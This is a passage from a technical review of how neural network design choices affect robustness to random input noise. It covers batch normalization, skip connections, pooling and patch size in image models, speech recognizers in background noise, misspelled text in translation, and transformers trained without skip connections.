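| Wide residual | Yes | 95.9% | 51.2% | 63.0% | 56.0% |

Batch normalization improved clean accuracy by about 1 point and lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise by 9 to 21 points. It increased the error at every severity of every kind of noise, but it raised the average error over all nineteen corruptions by only about 2 points.

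In this experiment, normalization matters more than the choice between a plain and a residual network. Without it, VGG-13 and the residual network are within about 1 point of each other under Gaussian and shot noise. The residual network loses more accuracy because it starts 3 points higher. With normalization, the residual network leads VGG-13 by 6 to 8 points under all three kinds of noise. This fits the prediction that, with random weights, batch normalization makes noise grow much faster in plain networks than in residual ones, but the two networks also differ in depth and width. The learning rate may also have contributed, since the normalized VGG-13's initial rate was ten times its counterpart's.

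Weight decay reduces the harm that normalization does to accuracy under noise. Galloway and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on enlarged MNIST digits and added noise with the same variance as the images. Normalizing one layer lowered accuracy under noise from 93.8% to 79.3% without weight decay, but only from 95.9% to 90.2% with it. In another MNIST experiment, plain networks without normalization became more robust to perturbations as they got deeper. The theory for random ReLU networks predicts that depth can only worsen the signal-to-noise ratio, so training must have changed how the layers affect noise.

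### Why normalization helped VGG-19

When Galloway and colleagues tested pretrained ImageNet networks, they found that normalization improved accuracy under noise. Adding normalization to VGG-19 had the same effect on ImageNet-C, a result that seems to contradict the ones above. Galloway and colleagues added Gaussian noise at a single level, with a reported variance of 1/4 on inputs scaled to a variance of 1. The table shows their results alongside the ImageNet-C result from Hendrycks and Dietterich. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the five with the highest scores.

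| Data and score | Network | Without batch norm | With batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, accuracy | VGG-8 | 83.6% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | VGG-8 | 79% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | VGG-13 | 78% | 67% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | VGG-11 | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | VGG-13 | 52.6% | 52.1% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | VGG-16 | 60.7% | 65.4% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | VGG-19 | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet-C, accuracy | VGG-19 | 21% | 27% |

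The two groups therefore agree about VGG-19, and their results differ by image size or network depth. Clean accuracy does not explain the difference, because normalization raised clean accuracy by roughly 1 to 2 points on both small and large images.

Difficulty in training is a more plausible explanation. On CIFAR-10, VGG-13 was the deepest plain network that Galloway and colleagues could train without normalization using standard starting weights, and one in ten of its runs failed. On ImageNet, normalization helped only the 16- and 19-layer networks. If these networks trained less well without it, the benefit to training could outweigh the harm that normalization does under noise. The ResNets fit this explanation because Fixup lets them train well without normalization, and removing normalization lowered their mCE. But normalization should then reduce the accuracy of VGG-11 and VGG-13 under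 noise on ImageNet, as it does on small images, and it does not. The ImageNet results also come from one pretrained copy of each network, so the cause remains uncertain.

The stated noise level is also doubtful. A variance of 1/4 is a σ of 0.5 on the scaled inputs, or about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is stronger than any Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, yet the same networks did much better in this test than on CIFAR-10-C. If 1/4 was the standard deviation, the noise would be about 0.06 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the two sets of results would agree. Comparisons within the test are still valid, because every network on a given dataset received the same noise.

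In the same test, ResNet-18 had a top-5 accuracy of 79.6% under noise, compared with 68.8% for the normalized VGG-19, although ResNet-18's clean accuracy was 3 points lower. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 makes more errors under Gaussian noise than the normalized VGG-19. ImageNet-C includes much stronger noise and counts only the top answer, so the ranking of the two networks may reverse as the noise grows. On CIFAR-10, the wide residual network's accuracy was 69% without normalization and 58% with it, well below VGG-8 in both cases. Galloway and colleagues note that the residual networks did worse and call for experiments that isolate the skip connection.

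### What a change in rank hides

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, looked for design choices that help under Gaussian noise by testing 1,174 pretrained models. On ImageNet, the noise had a σ between 0.2 and 0.44 on the 0–1 scale, about as strong as the upper half of ImageNet-C. They ranked the models by accuracy with and without noise and scored each by

rank difference = rank under noise − clean rank.

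A negative score means that the model moved up. The idea is that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as σ increases, at a rate ρ that differs between models. Two models with clean accuracies p₁ and p₂ then change places at

σ = (p₁ − p₂) / (ρ₁ − ρ₂).

If one model starts at 80% accuracy and loses 60 points per unit of σ, and another starts at 78% and loses 50, the second overtakes the first at σ = 0.2. A model's rank difference is the number of models that overtake it minus the number it overtakes.

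Four patterns appeared among models that moved up in rank: larger filters in the first layer, smaller input images, average pooling instead of max pooling, and vision transformers trained on labelled images instead of with CLIP, a method that matches pictures with their captions. The largest improvement was 506 places. None of the patterns concerns skip connections.

A good rank difference does not necessarily mean that a model is more accurate under noise, or even that it loses less accuracy. Vision transformers show this clearly. Their first layer cuts the image into patches and applies its filters once to each, so the patch size is also the filter size. The table compares 16- and 32-pixel patches in transformers with the same training, at an image size of 224 by 224:

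| Training | Patch size | Clean | Under noise | Loss (points) | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 | 79.2% | 62.2% | 16.9 | −375 |
| ImageNet | 32 | 74.9% | 58.4% | 16.5 | −506 |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 16 | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | −65 |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 32 | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | −327 |
| CLIP, then ImageNet | 16 | 85.3% | 67.1% | 18.2 | +158 |
| CLIP, then ImageNet | 32 | 81.9% | 63.9% | 18.0 | −163 |

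Models with larger patches have the better rank difference in every pair, but they are 3 to 6 points less accurate under noise and lose about as much accuracy as those with smaller patches, or more. Kim and colleagues recommend the transformer with 32-pixel patches and ImageNet-21K pre-training as an example of robust design, yet the 16-pixel version is more accurate under noise and loses less accuracy.

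One reason is that the best models have little room to rise. A model ranked 50th can gain at most 49 places, while one ranked 1,075th can gain over a thousand. The models are also unevenly spaced in accuracy. One percentage point covers about 60 places near the top of the clean ranking, but only about 20 near rank 1,100. The score also depends on which other models are in the collection, and many of these are closely related. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute value of the score does not measure robustness, and use it to compare pairs of designs, but the table shows that it can mislead in those comparisons too. Like effective robustness, the score compares a model with others of similar clean accuracy.

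### Larger filters and smaller images

The theoretical argument for large first-layer filters is about averaging. If white noise of variance σ² enters a filter with weights w, the output noise has a variance of

σ² · (sum of all w²).

A filter that averages a square of k by k pixels has k² weights of 1/k² each, so the squares of the weights sum to 1/k². Kim and colleagues prove that the noise energy falls at least as fast as a constant divided by k² for any family of filters that suppress high frequencies strongly enough. For plain averaging, going from a 3 by 3 filter to a 7 by 7 filter reduces the noise variance from 11% to 2% of its original value, a reduction of 7.4 decibels.

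That gain applies to the broad parts of an image, which averaging leaves intact. Averaging also removes fine detail, so the noise energy alone does not determine how well a network can classify the result. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter removed most of the noise power but improved accuracy under shot noise by only 6 points. Trained filters also do not necessarily average. An edge detector subtracts neighbouring pixels, which removes broad patterns and keeps much of the noise. A larger filter can learn to average more, but training on clean images does little to encourage this.

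Shrinking an image has a similar effect. Averaging each s by s block of pixels into one value reduces the noise variance by a factor of s². Other smoothing filters reduce it at about the same rate if their size grows in proportion to s.

The evidence that smaller images help is stronger than the evidence that larger patches do. Six pairs of transformers with 16-pixel patches share the same training but differ in image size, either 224 by 224 or 384 by 384 pixels. The model with larger images is always more accurate without noise, but in five of the six pairs the model with smaller images is more accurate under noise and loses less accuracy. In a pair trained only on ImageNet, for example, noise lowers accuracy from 79.2% to 62.2% at the smaller size and from 81.1% to 60.2% at the larger.

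### Average and max pooling

Pooling shrinks a channel by replacing each small window with one number, either the average or the largest value. Averaging m values with independent noise of variance σ² reduces the variance to σ²/m and leaves the mean unchanged. The maximum is biased, because it tends to select a value that noise has raised. If all the values in the window are equal without noise, the errors are as follows:

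| Window | Average: squared error | Maximum: bias | Maximum: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 0.25σ² | 1.03σ | 1.55σ² |
| 3 by 3 | 0.11σ² | 1.49σ | 2.56σ² |

If one value is much larger than the others, max pooling outputs that value with its own noise, and the squared error is σ². Max pooling therefore has its largest error in flat areas.

Most of the error in those areas is a constant shift. For a 3 by 3 window, the bias accounts for 86% of the squared error, and the remaining variance is 0.36σ². Batch normalization with stored statistics would pass the shift on to later layers, while re-estimated statistics could remove much of it. This suggests that average pooling should help less in a network that adapts to noisy images, but these experiments do not test that.

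Kim and colleagues tested pooling directly by training ResNet-50-D, a variant of ResNet-50 that starts with three small filters in a row, on five sets of photographs. They changed only the pooling at the start of the network and averaged five runs. They trained the networks without noise and tested them with noise of σ between 0.1 and 0.22 on the 0–1 scale. In the column "one value", the network keeps the value at a fixed position in each window and discards the rest.

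| Photographs | Clean, max | Clean, average | Noise, max | Noise, one value | Noise, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% | 45.2% | 53.6% |
| Caltech-101 objects | 80.5% | 81.6% | 59.8% | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| Aircraft | 68.8% | 69.6% | 31.5% | 26.9% | 44.8% |
| Birds | 67.3% | 65.9% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Cars | 84.8% | 83.2% | 54.8% | 51.6% | 55.3% |

Average pooling was the most accurate under noise on all five sets, with little effect on clean accuracy. Its lead over max pooling ranged from 13 points on aircraft to half a point on cars, and the lead on cars was smaller than the variation between runs. In the deeper ResNet-101-D, the gains ranged from 10 points on aircraft to 0.4 points on cars. Also using average pooling for all later downsampling added little on most sets, so the early pooling layer matters most.

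The theory explains why average pooling came first, but not why max pooling did better than keeping one value on four of the five sets. In flat areas, keeping one value has a squared error of σ², less than half that of a 3 by 3 maximum. Max pooling may make up for its extra noise by keeping strong responses that the other method discards. In a real network, the noise in neighbouring values is also correlated, because the filters that produce them cover some of the same pixels, so averaging removes less noise than the formula predicts.

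### Input scaling

The constants that rescale the input image also differ between networks. CLIP divides each colour channel by a standard deviation between 0.26 and 0.28, while many transformers trained on labelled images divide by 0.5. Noise with a σ of 0.1 therefore has a σ of about 0.38 after rescaling for CLIP and 0.2 for the others. Kim and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on how much a disturbance can change the output, and the bound is up to 1.91 times as high with CLIP's constants.

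But dividing by a smaller number enlarges the image as much as the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The first layer could also undo the change completely with smaller weights. The bound does not account for this, because it assumes the rest of the network stays equally sensitive.

Even so, the constants made a large difference in experiments. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained transformers on photographs of pets with either set of constants and then added noise:

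| Pre-training | Clean, CLIP constants | Clean, divisor 0.5 | Noise, CLIP constants | Noise, divisor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 91.9% | 93.2% | 70.2% | 77.3% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B data | 90.5% | 92.8% | 54.0% | 75.6% |
| Labelled ImageNet images | 94.9% | 94.4% | 88.2% | 89.2% |
| Labelled ImageNet-21K images | 95.2% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 92.6% |

The CLIP models gained 7 and 22 points under noise, but the models trained on labelled images gained only about 1. If the scale alone made a network fragile, all four should have benefited. The effect may depend on how fine-tuning changes CLIP's weights, since the input scale also changes how much effect each training step has. Clean accuracy also improved in both CLIP models, which suggests that fine-tuning itself went better. Replacing individual blocks of a CLIP model with blocks from another transformer did not produce a comparable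 gain.

### Compared with skip connections

VGG networks have 3 by 3 filters in the first layer and use max pooling five times. The original ResNets start with 7 by 7 filters, use max pooling once and average over all positions at the end. By the rules above, ResNets should do better under noise even without their skip connections. But the normalized VGG-19 does nearly as well as ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise. Either these choices matter less in networks trained on clean images than the theory suggests, or something else in ResNet-50, such as its greater depth, cancels their benefit. The plain and residual networks in He et al. share the same first layer and pooling, so these choices would not confound a comparison between them under noise.

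On CIFAR-10-C, changing the skip connections can affect accuracy under noise as much as changing the normalization. Removing batch normalization raised VGG-13's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 43.6% to 64.5%, while Yang and colleagues' damping, which weakens the skip connections, raised ResNet-110's from 43.8% to 71.0%. Damping keeps batch normalization, so its benefit might partly come from reducing a problem that normalization creates. Testing damped and ordinary residual networks with and without normalization would show whether the two gains add up.

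## Speech and text models under noise

Most current speech recognizers and language models are transformers, which have skip connections throughout, so there are few plain networks to compare them with. Older speech recognizers included both residual and plain networks, and a few experiments compared the two on noisy recordings.

### Noise in sound and in text

A sound recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second. To test a recognizer in noise, experimenters add a scaled noise recording n to the speech s:

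x = s + gn.

For a signal-to-noise ratio of R decibels, the scale is

g = √(Pₛ / (Pₙ · 10^(R/10))),

where Pₛ and Pₙ are the average squared values of the speech and the noise. The noise has 1% of the power of the speech at 20 decibels, 10% at 10 decibels and the same power at 0 decibels.

The signal-to-noise ratio depends on whether the recording's average power includes pauses. If half of a recording is silent, its average power is 3 decibels below that of the speech itself. Noise mixed in at a nominal ratio of 10 decibels is then 13 decibels weaker than the speech. *Moonshine* (2024), which presents a recognizer for live transcription, removes the quiet sections before calculating the ratio. It also reports that the fan of a busy tablet computer gave ratios of 9 to 17 decibels, depending on the speaker.

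Many recognizers first convert the sound to a spectrogram, which holds the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band at each moment. On this scale, even white noise fills in the quiet parts of the spectrogram and leaves the loud parts almost unchanged. It raises the value by only about 0.04 decibels on average where the speech has 100 times the energy of the noise, but by about 20 decibels where the noise has 100 times the energy of the speech.

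The standard score is the word error rate:

WER = (substituted words + missing words + inserted words) / words actually spoken.

It can exceed 100%, because a recognizer can insert any number of words. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%.

Noise in text consists of changes to characters or words, such as swapped or dropped letters and misspellings. Language models split text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, rather than reading letters directly. They then look up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. A tokenizer might have a single token for "noise" but none for "nosie", which it could split into "nos" and "ie". Swapping two letters would then replace one vector with two different ones and move every later token along by one position.

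A typo that replaces one token with another causes a large, non-Gaussian disturbance at that position. If the vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the difference between the two vectors has twice the variance of the original, so the signal-to-noise ratio there is −3 decibels. Averaged over a sentence of 20 tokens, the ratio is 10 decibels, about the same as for the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, but all the noise falls on one token. The formula that estimates a classifier's error from its margin and gradient assumes that the noise can be made as small as necessary. A typo has a minimum size, so experimenters vary the share of words they change rather than the size of each change.

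### Speech recognition at different noise levels

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced Whisper, a transformer trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. They compared it with 14 models trained at least partly on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. They tested all the models on LibriSpeech with either white noise or the chatter and background sounds of a pub added.

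At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, where the noise is barely audible, many of the other models made fewer errors than Whisper. Their error rates rose faster as the noise grew, and all of them did worse than Whisper in pub noise at ratios below 10 decibels. Radford and colleagues plot these results without listing the values.

The large version of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, both transformers, each have a word error rate of 2.7% on clean audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. On CHiME-6, which consists of conversations at dinner parties, Whisper's error rate is 25.5% and wav2vec 2.0's is 65.8%. Whisper's training data probably explain much of this difference. Skip connections cannot explain it, because both models have them. Dinner parties also differ from audiobooks in vocabulary, speaking style and echo, so noise accounts for only part of the increase in error rates between the two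 datasets.

Later work suggests that Whisper's robustness to noise comes largely from its encoder, which processes the sound before the decoder writes the words. *Distil-Whisper* (2023) describes a smaller model that keeps Whisper's encoder unchanged and has a new, shorter decoder. In pub noise below 10 decibels, the smaller model's error rate approached Whisper's, while models trained on LibriSpeech lost more accuracy.

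Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) built *Speech Robust Bench*, a benchmark similar to ImageNet-C. It has 114 kinds of disturbance, including white noise and real background noise at 10, 20, 30 and 40 decibels. The basic score is the rise in word error rate from clean to disturbed speech. As in ImageNet-C, they divide this rise by a measure of difficulty, here an estimate of how much the sound quality has fallen, so the resulting scores are not percentage points. The table shows these scores for several English models. Lower scores are better.

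| Model | Clean word error rate | Background noise score | White noise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion weights | 5.9% | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Canary, 1 billion weights | 6.0% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 26.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7% | 13.1 | 17.6 |

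Whisper large and the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 are about equally accurate on clean speech, but wav2vec 2.0 has a background noise score four times as high. Whisper loses the least accuracy in background noise, while Parakeet loses the least in white noise. Parakeet makes fewer errors than Whisper on clean speech, so it may still make fewer in background noise.

Larger Whisper models are both deeper and wider. The base version has 6 blocks each in its encoder and decoder, the medium version has 24, and the large version has 32. Going from base to medium greatly reduces the accuracy lost to noise, but going from medium to large makes little difference. Greater depth therefore does not seem to make these residual models more sensitive to noise, although the benefit of having more weights could hide any harm from depth.

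Shah and colleagues found that model size was related to robustness across all their models, while the amount of training data had only a minor influence. Radford and colleagues' experiments suggest a larger role for data. When they trained the same medium-sized Whisper model on subsets of their data, its average error rate on 12 English datasets fell from 30.5% with 3,405 hours to 14.4% with 13,621 hours, and to 9.9% with the full 681,070 hours. The two results do not directly conflict, because Shah and colleagues measured the rise in error across models that differed in design and kind of training data, while Radford and colleagues measured the total error of one design on datasets that were not always noisy.

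The tests on Speech Robust Bench stop at 10 decibels. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) goes down to −20 decibels with Whisper models trained further on Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia. The smallest model had these word error rates in one of the two languages after training on clean recordings:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No added noise | 60.4% |
| 20 dB | 63.2% |
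| 10 dB | 72.2% |
| 5 dB | 84.0% |
| 0 dB | 101.5% |
| −10 dB | 148.9% |
| −20 dB | 121.8% |

The error rate barely changes at first, then rises steeply as the noise approaches the strength of the speech. At 0 decibels and below, an empty transcript would have scored better. The error rate is lower at −20 than at −10 decibels, perhaps because the model inserts fewer false words when it can no longer detect speech. The larger Whisper models lost less accuracy than the smaller ones.

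Speech recognition accuracy depends on the kind of noise as well as its strength. *Large Language Models are Efficient Learners of Noise-Robust Speech Recognition* (2024) reports a baseline word error rate of 8.0% with a crying baby in the background, 8.4% with a helicopter and 22.6% with a crowd at a party. Other voices occupy the same frequencies as the speaker's, and a recognizer may transcribe the wrong person.

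### Plain and residual acoustic models

Before transformers became common, many speech recognizers used a neural network only as an acoustic model, which estimates the speech sounds in each short stretch of a recording. A separate system then turned these estimates into words. Some of these networks were plain, and making them deeper did not always make them less accurate in noise.

Qian and Woodland (2016), in *Very Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Robust Speech Recognition*, trained plain convolutional networks of different depths on clean and noisy recordings from Aurora 4, a set of newspaper sentences read aloud. The noisy recordings include six kinds of noise, such as street traffic and restaurant chatter. Each network had four fully connected layers after the convolutional ones.

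| Convolutional layers | Clean error | Error under noise | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.11% | 7.00% | 2.89 points |
| 6 | 3.94% | 6.86% | 2.92 points |
| 8 | 3.72% | 6.57% | 2.85 points |
| 10 | 4.13% | 6.62% | 2.49 points |
| 10, with padding | 3.27% | 5.61% | 2.34 points |

Padding adds zeros around the edges of the spectrogram so that the filters can make better use of the values there. The error under noise is 1.6 to 1.8 times the clean error in every row, although Qian and Woodland emphasize the gains on noisy speech. The deeper networks appear to recognize speech better overall rather than handle noise unusually well. They also received longer stretches of sound or more frequency bands, so depth is not the only change.

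These results do not contradict the theory that random plain networks amplify noise with depth, because the networks were trained on the same kinds of noise they were tested on. Training conditions can matter much more than depth. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) reports that a deep network trained only on clean speech had an average word error rate of 30.6% on Aurora 4, including recordings from other microphones. Qian and Woodland's fully connected baseline, trained on noisy speech, reached 11.1%.

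The effect of skip connections is clearer in recurrent networks, which process a recording one moment at a time. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries information forward in memory cells, and trainable gates between 0 and 1 control what it keeps. *Highway Long Short-Term Memory RNNs for Distant Speech Recognition* (2015) adds gated connections between the memory cells of successive layers and reports fewer errors than with standard LSTMs. Jaeyoung Kim, El-Khamy and Lee (2017), in *Residual LSTM*, instead added each layer's input x to its new output m:

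h = o · (m + x),

where o is the output gate. They compared the designs on meetings from the AMI collection, recorded by a single distant microphone. The table gives word error rates for passages where only one person speaks.

| Layers | Plain LSTM | Highway LSTM | Residual LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.4% | 42.2% | 41.9% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 42.2% | 41.4% |
| 10 | 48.2% | 44.8% | 41.0% |

At 10 layers, the residual LSTM leads the plain one by 7 points, but this gap again seems to come from the degradation problem. The 10-layer highway LSTM had a higher training loss than the 3-layer one, and the plain LSTM lost even more accuracy with depth than the highway LSTM did. At 3 layers, where all the designs train well, the residual LSTM leads the plain one by only half a point. The experiment has no test on clean speech, so it cannot show whether skip connections reduce the accuracy lost to noise.

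The output gate also weakens the skip connection. If the gate stays at 1/√2 in each of ten layers, only about 3% of the original input reaches the end along the direct path. Jaeyoung Kim and colleagues first tried a skip connection that bypassed the gate, and it performed much worse because the layer outputs kept growing. A weaker skip connection also helped Yang and colleagues' image networks, but those networks were trained on clean inputs and tested on noisy ones.

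*CNN-based MultiChannel End-to-End Speech Recognition for everyday home environments* (2018) comes closer to separating noise from overall accuracy. It adds residual connections to a convolutional encoder and measures the word error rate on AMI meetings with both headset and distant microphones:

| AMI recordings | Without residual connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| Headset, development set | 29.4% | 28.1% |
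| Distant, development set | 45.3% | 43.7% |
| Headset, evaluation set | 30.1% | 29.1% |
| Distant, evaluation set | 49.0% | 47.6% |

The residual connections lowered the error rate by 1.0 to 1.3 points on headset recordings and by 1.4 to 1.6 points on distant ones. The gap between the two kinds of recording shrank by only 0.3 or 0.4 points, from 18.9 to 18.5 on the evaluation set, so most of the benefit seems to be better recognition in general. The distant microphones also pick up echo, so even this small change may not come from better handling of noise.

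On CHiME-5, another set of dinner party recordings, the residual connections lowered the error rate from 85.4% to 85.1% with a distant microphone array and raised it from 55.6% to 55.8% with microphones worn by the speakers. These differences are too small to favour either design.

Two other studies report an advantage for networks with skip connections, but they compare different designs. Li and Vu (2021), in *Investigation of Densely Connected Convolutional Networks with Domain Adversarial Learning*, found DenseNets more robust to noise than fully connected and ordinary convolutional networks. *Transfer Learning-Based Deep Residual Learning for Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that a residual network recognized 98.9% of clean spoken digits and 91.2% of noisy ones, beating a plain convolutional network and several LSTMs in both cases. The residual network was first pretrained on another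 task, which may account for some of its lead.

### Misspelled text

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation systems on misspelled text. They used four kinds of artificial noise, which turn "noise" into:

- "nosie", by swapping two neighbouring letters inside the word,
- "nisoe", by shuffling all letters except the first and last,
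- "iones", by shuffling all letters,
- "noide", by replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

They also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing. The BLEU scores below are for German-to-English translation. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of a human translation.

| System | Clean text | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | All letters shuffled | Real mistakes |
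|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |

Nematus uses pieces of words as tokens, while the other two systems process individual characters. On clean text, Nematus and charCNN are about equally good. With keyboard typos, charCNN scores ten times as high, though its translations are still poor. This fits the example of "nosie", which shows that a typo can replace all of a word's tokens while leaving most of its characters the same. The systems also differ in other ways, so the type of input may not be the only reason.

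Real mistakes look less harmful than artificial ones mainly because there were fewer of them. Belinkov and Bisk changed nearly every word of at least four letters in the letter-swapping test, but they had real mistakes for only about 40% of the German words. Google Translate's score on German fell from 38.7 to 18.6 with real mistakes, and accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell checker raised it only to 25.0. For Czech, the spell checker lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2.

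A system can also ignore the order of letters by design. Belinkov and Bisk represented each word by the average of its character vectors, so shuffling the letters had no effect. From French to English, this system had a BLEU score of 34.3 on both clean and shuffled text, whereas charCNN scored 42.5 on clean text and 1.7 on fully shuffled text. But the averaging system scored only 4.3 on text with keyboard typos, compared with 8.3 for charCNN. Averaging, like blurring an image, removes one kind of noise but also some useful information. Training on misspelled text can preserve more of that information. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that adding artificial typos to the training data raised one system's BLEU score on real mistakes from 12.5 to 23.3.

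These systems are much older and smaller than current large language models, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models understand misspelled text. Large language models learn from web text, which contains many common typos, so they may have learned that "nosie" usually means "noise". Rare misspellings could still cause problems because most of these models also use pieces of words as tokens.

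Large language models can also correct words that a speech recognizer has misheard. In *Large Language Models are Efficient Learners of Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*, such corrections lowered the average word error rate on CHiME-4, a set of noisy recordings, from 12.8% to 5.3%. With a party crowd in the background, the error rate fell only from 22.6% to 19.6%. A language model can use context to replace an unlikely word, but this is harder when background voices cause the recognizer to write words that also make sense, or when the recognizer misses too much of the sentence.

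### Why transformers need skip connections

A transformer block updates the token vectors X in two steps:

X ← αX + β · attention(norm(X))

X ← αX + β · MLP(norm(X)).

The MLP is a small fully connected network that processes each token separately, and norm rescales each token's vector. Usually α and β are both 1. Setting α to 0 removes the skip connections and gives the transformer equivalent of a plain network.

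In the attention step, each token receives a weighted average of the vectors of all tokens. Repeated averaging makes the tokens more alike. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4. After one step, their values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.2. A skip connection adds the original values back, which gives 0.4 and 1.6, a difference of 1.2.

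Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, proved that without skip connections or MLPs, the shrinkage can accelerate with depth. Let r be the size of the differences between tokens after subtracting what all tokens share. Under their assumptions, one layer leaves at most

c · r³,

where c depends on the weights and the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. With c = 1, an initial difference of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The power of three arises because the attention weights depend on the differences between tokens. As the tokens become more alike, the weights become more equal, and the next layer averages the tokens more thoroughly.

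This process, known as rank collapse, ends with every token having the same vector, so the network can no longer identify which word was in which position. The averaging also reduces noise in the tokens, but this helps little because the signal shrinks too, as in an ordered random network.

Skip connections give the signal a path around all the attention layers, which can preserve the differences between tokens at any depth. Layer normalization alone does not prevent these differences from collapsing. MLPs can slow the collapse by enlarging the differences, but Dong and colleagues point out that this can make the model more sensitive to input perturbations. Removing skip connections could therefore require MLPs that amplify noise more strongly.

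This makes a simple comparison of plain and residual transformers uninformative, since a model that has lost the differences between its tokens will fail on clean text too. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) cites experiments in which vision transformers failed to train without skip connections around attention, but performed only slightly worse without those around the MLPs.

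*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) tested text models by keeping the first 2, 6 or 10 layers of a pretrained transformer and training them to classify the sentiment of sentences. Versions with skip connections had lower training error at every depth. But the original model was pretrained with skip connections, which puts the versions without them at a disadvantage. The experiment also measured training error on ordinary text, not accuracy under noise.

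### Training transformers without skip connections

Better starting weights can prevent rank collapse. Bobby He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, chose the initial attention matrices so that their effects largely cancel from layer to layer. If the matrix in layer l is

A_l = L_l · L_(l−1)⁻¹,

then the product over all layers up to l is L_l · L₀⁻¹, because the factors in between cancel. In their main method, the similarity between the tokens at positions i and j in layer l is

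e^(−γ_l |i − j|).

Here γ_l may fall with depth, making tokens more alike in deeper layers, but it must stay above zero so that they don't become identical. At γ_l = 0.1, the similarity is 0.90 between neighbouring tokens and 0.37 between tokens ten positions apart.

With this method, deep transformers without skip connections or normalization matched the training loss of standard ones on two text collections, after about five times as many training steps. This makes them a better starting point for a noise test than a standard transformer with its skip connections removed. But they also lack normalization, so a fair comparison would also need residual transformers without normalization. Bobby He and colleagues trained such transformers about as fast as standard ones.

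Bobby He and colleagues also tried a simpler method that replaces the attention matrix A with αI + βA, where I is the identity matrix. At the start of training, α is 1 and β is 0, so each token attends only to itself. As they note, this adds a skip connection inside the attention step, so the design is not strictly free of skip connections. Yu and Tomasi's plain networks were similar, in that their starting weights included a copy of the input.

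*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) combines several changes to training and examines the effect of quantization, which rounds the numbers inside a network to save memory and computation. If a few values are very large, the rounding steps must be wide enough to cover them, and ordinary values lose precision. Doubling the range with the same number of steps raises the rounding noise by 6 decibels. In the transformers without skip connections, the values were close to normally distributed, with few such outliers, and the rounding errors were small. This robustness to rounding errors may not carry over to noisy input. Very deep versions remain hard to train, according to the paper.

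*Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) removes the skip connections from the encoder of a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The decoder receives features from several depths of the encoder, so the deeper blocks don't have to preserve everything needed to reconstruct the image. Diffusion models train on noisy images, so this encoder's performance on them would not show how well a plain transformer trained on clean data handles noise.

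These results concern training speed, rounding errors and learned features, not how accuracy falls as input noise increases. Speech recognition may be the easiest task on which to compare residual and plain networks under noise, because experimenters can vary the signal-to-noise ratio continuously, which they cannot do with typos. They could start by removing only the skip connections around the MLPs, which seems to reduce accuracy on clean data only slightly. If the recognizer were equally accurate on clean speech with and without those connections, its error rates at different noise levels would show whether they help against noise, though not whether the skip connections around attention do.

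## Training on noise, and how far the gain carries to other shifts

Most of the image networks compared so far were trained only on clean images and then tested on noisy ones. Adding noise to the training images can raise accuracy under noise by about 30 percentage points, far more than the difference between published plain and residual networks. The improvement extends to similar kinds of noise and partly to blur, but not to fog. Whether training on noise helps when the test photographs come from a different real-world set than the training photographs is much more doubtful.

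### Why training on noise works

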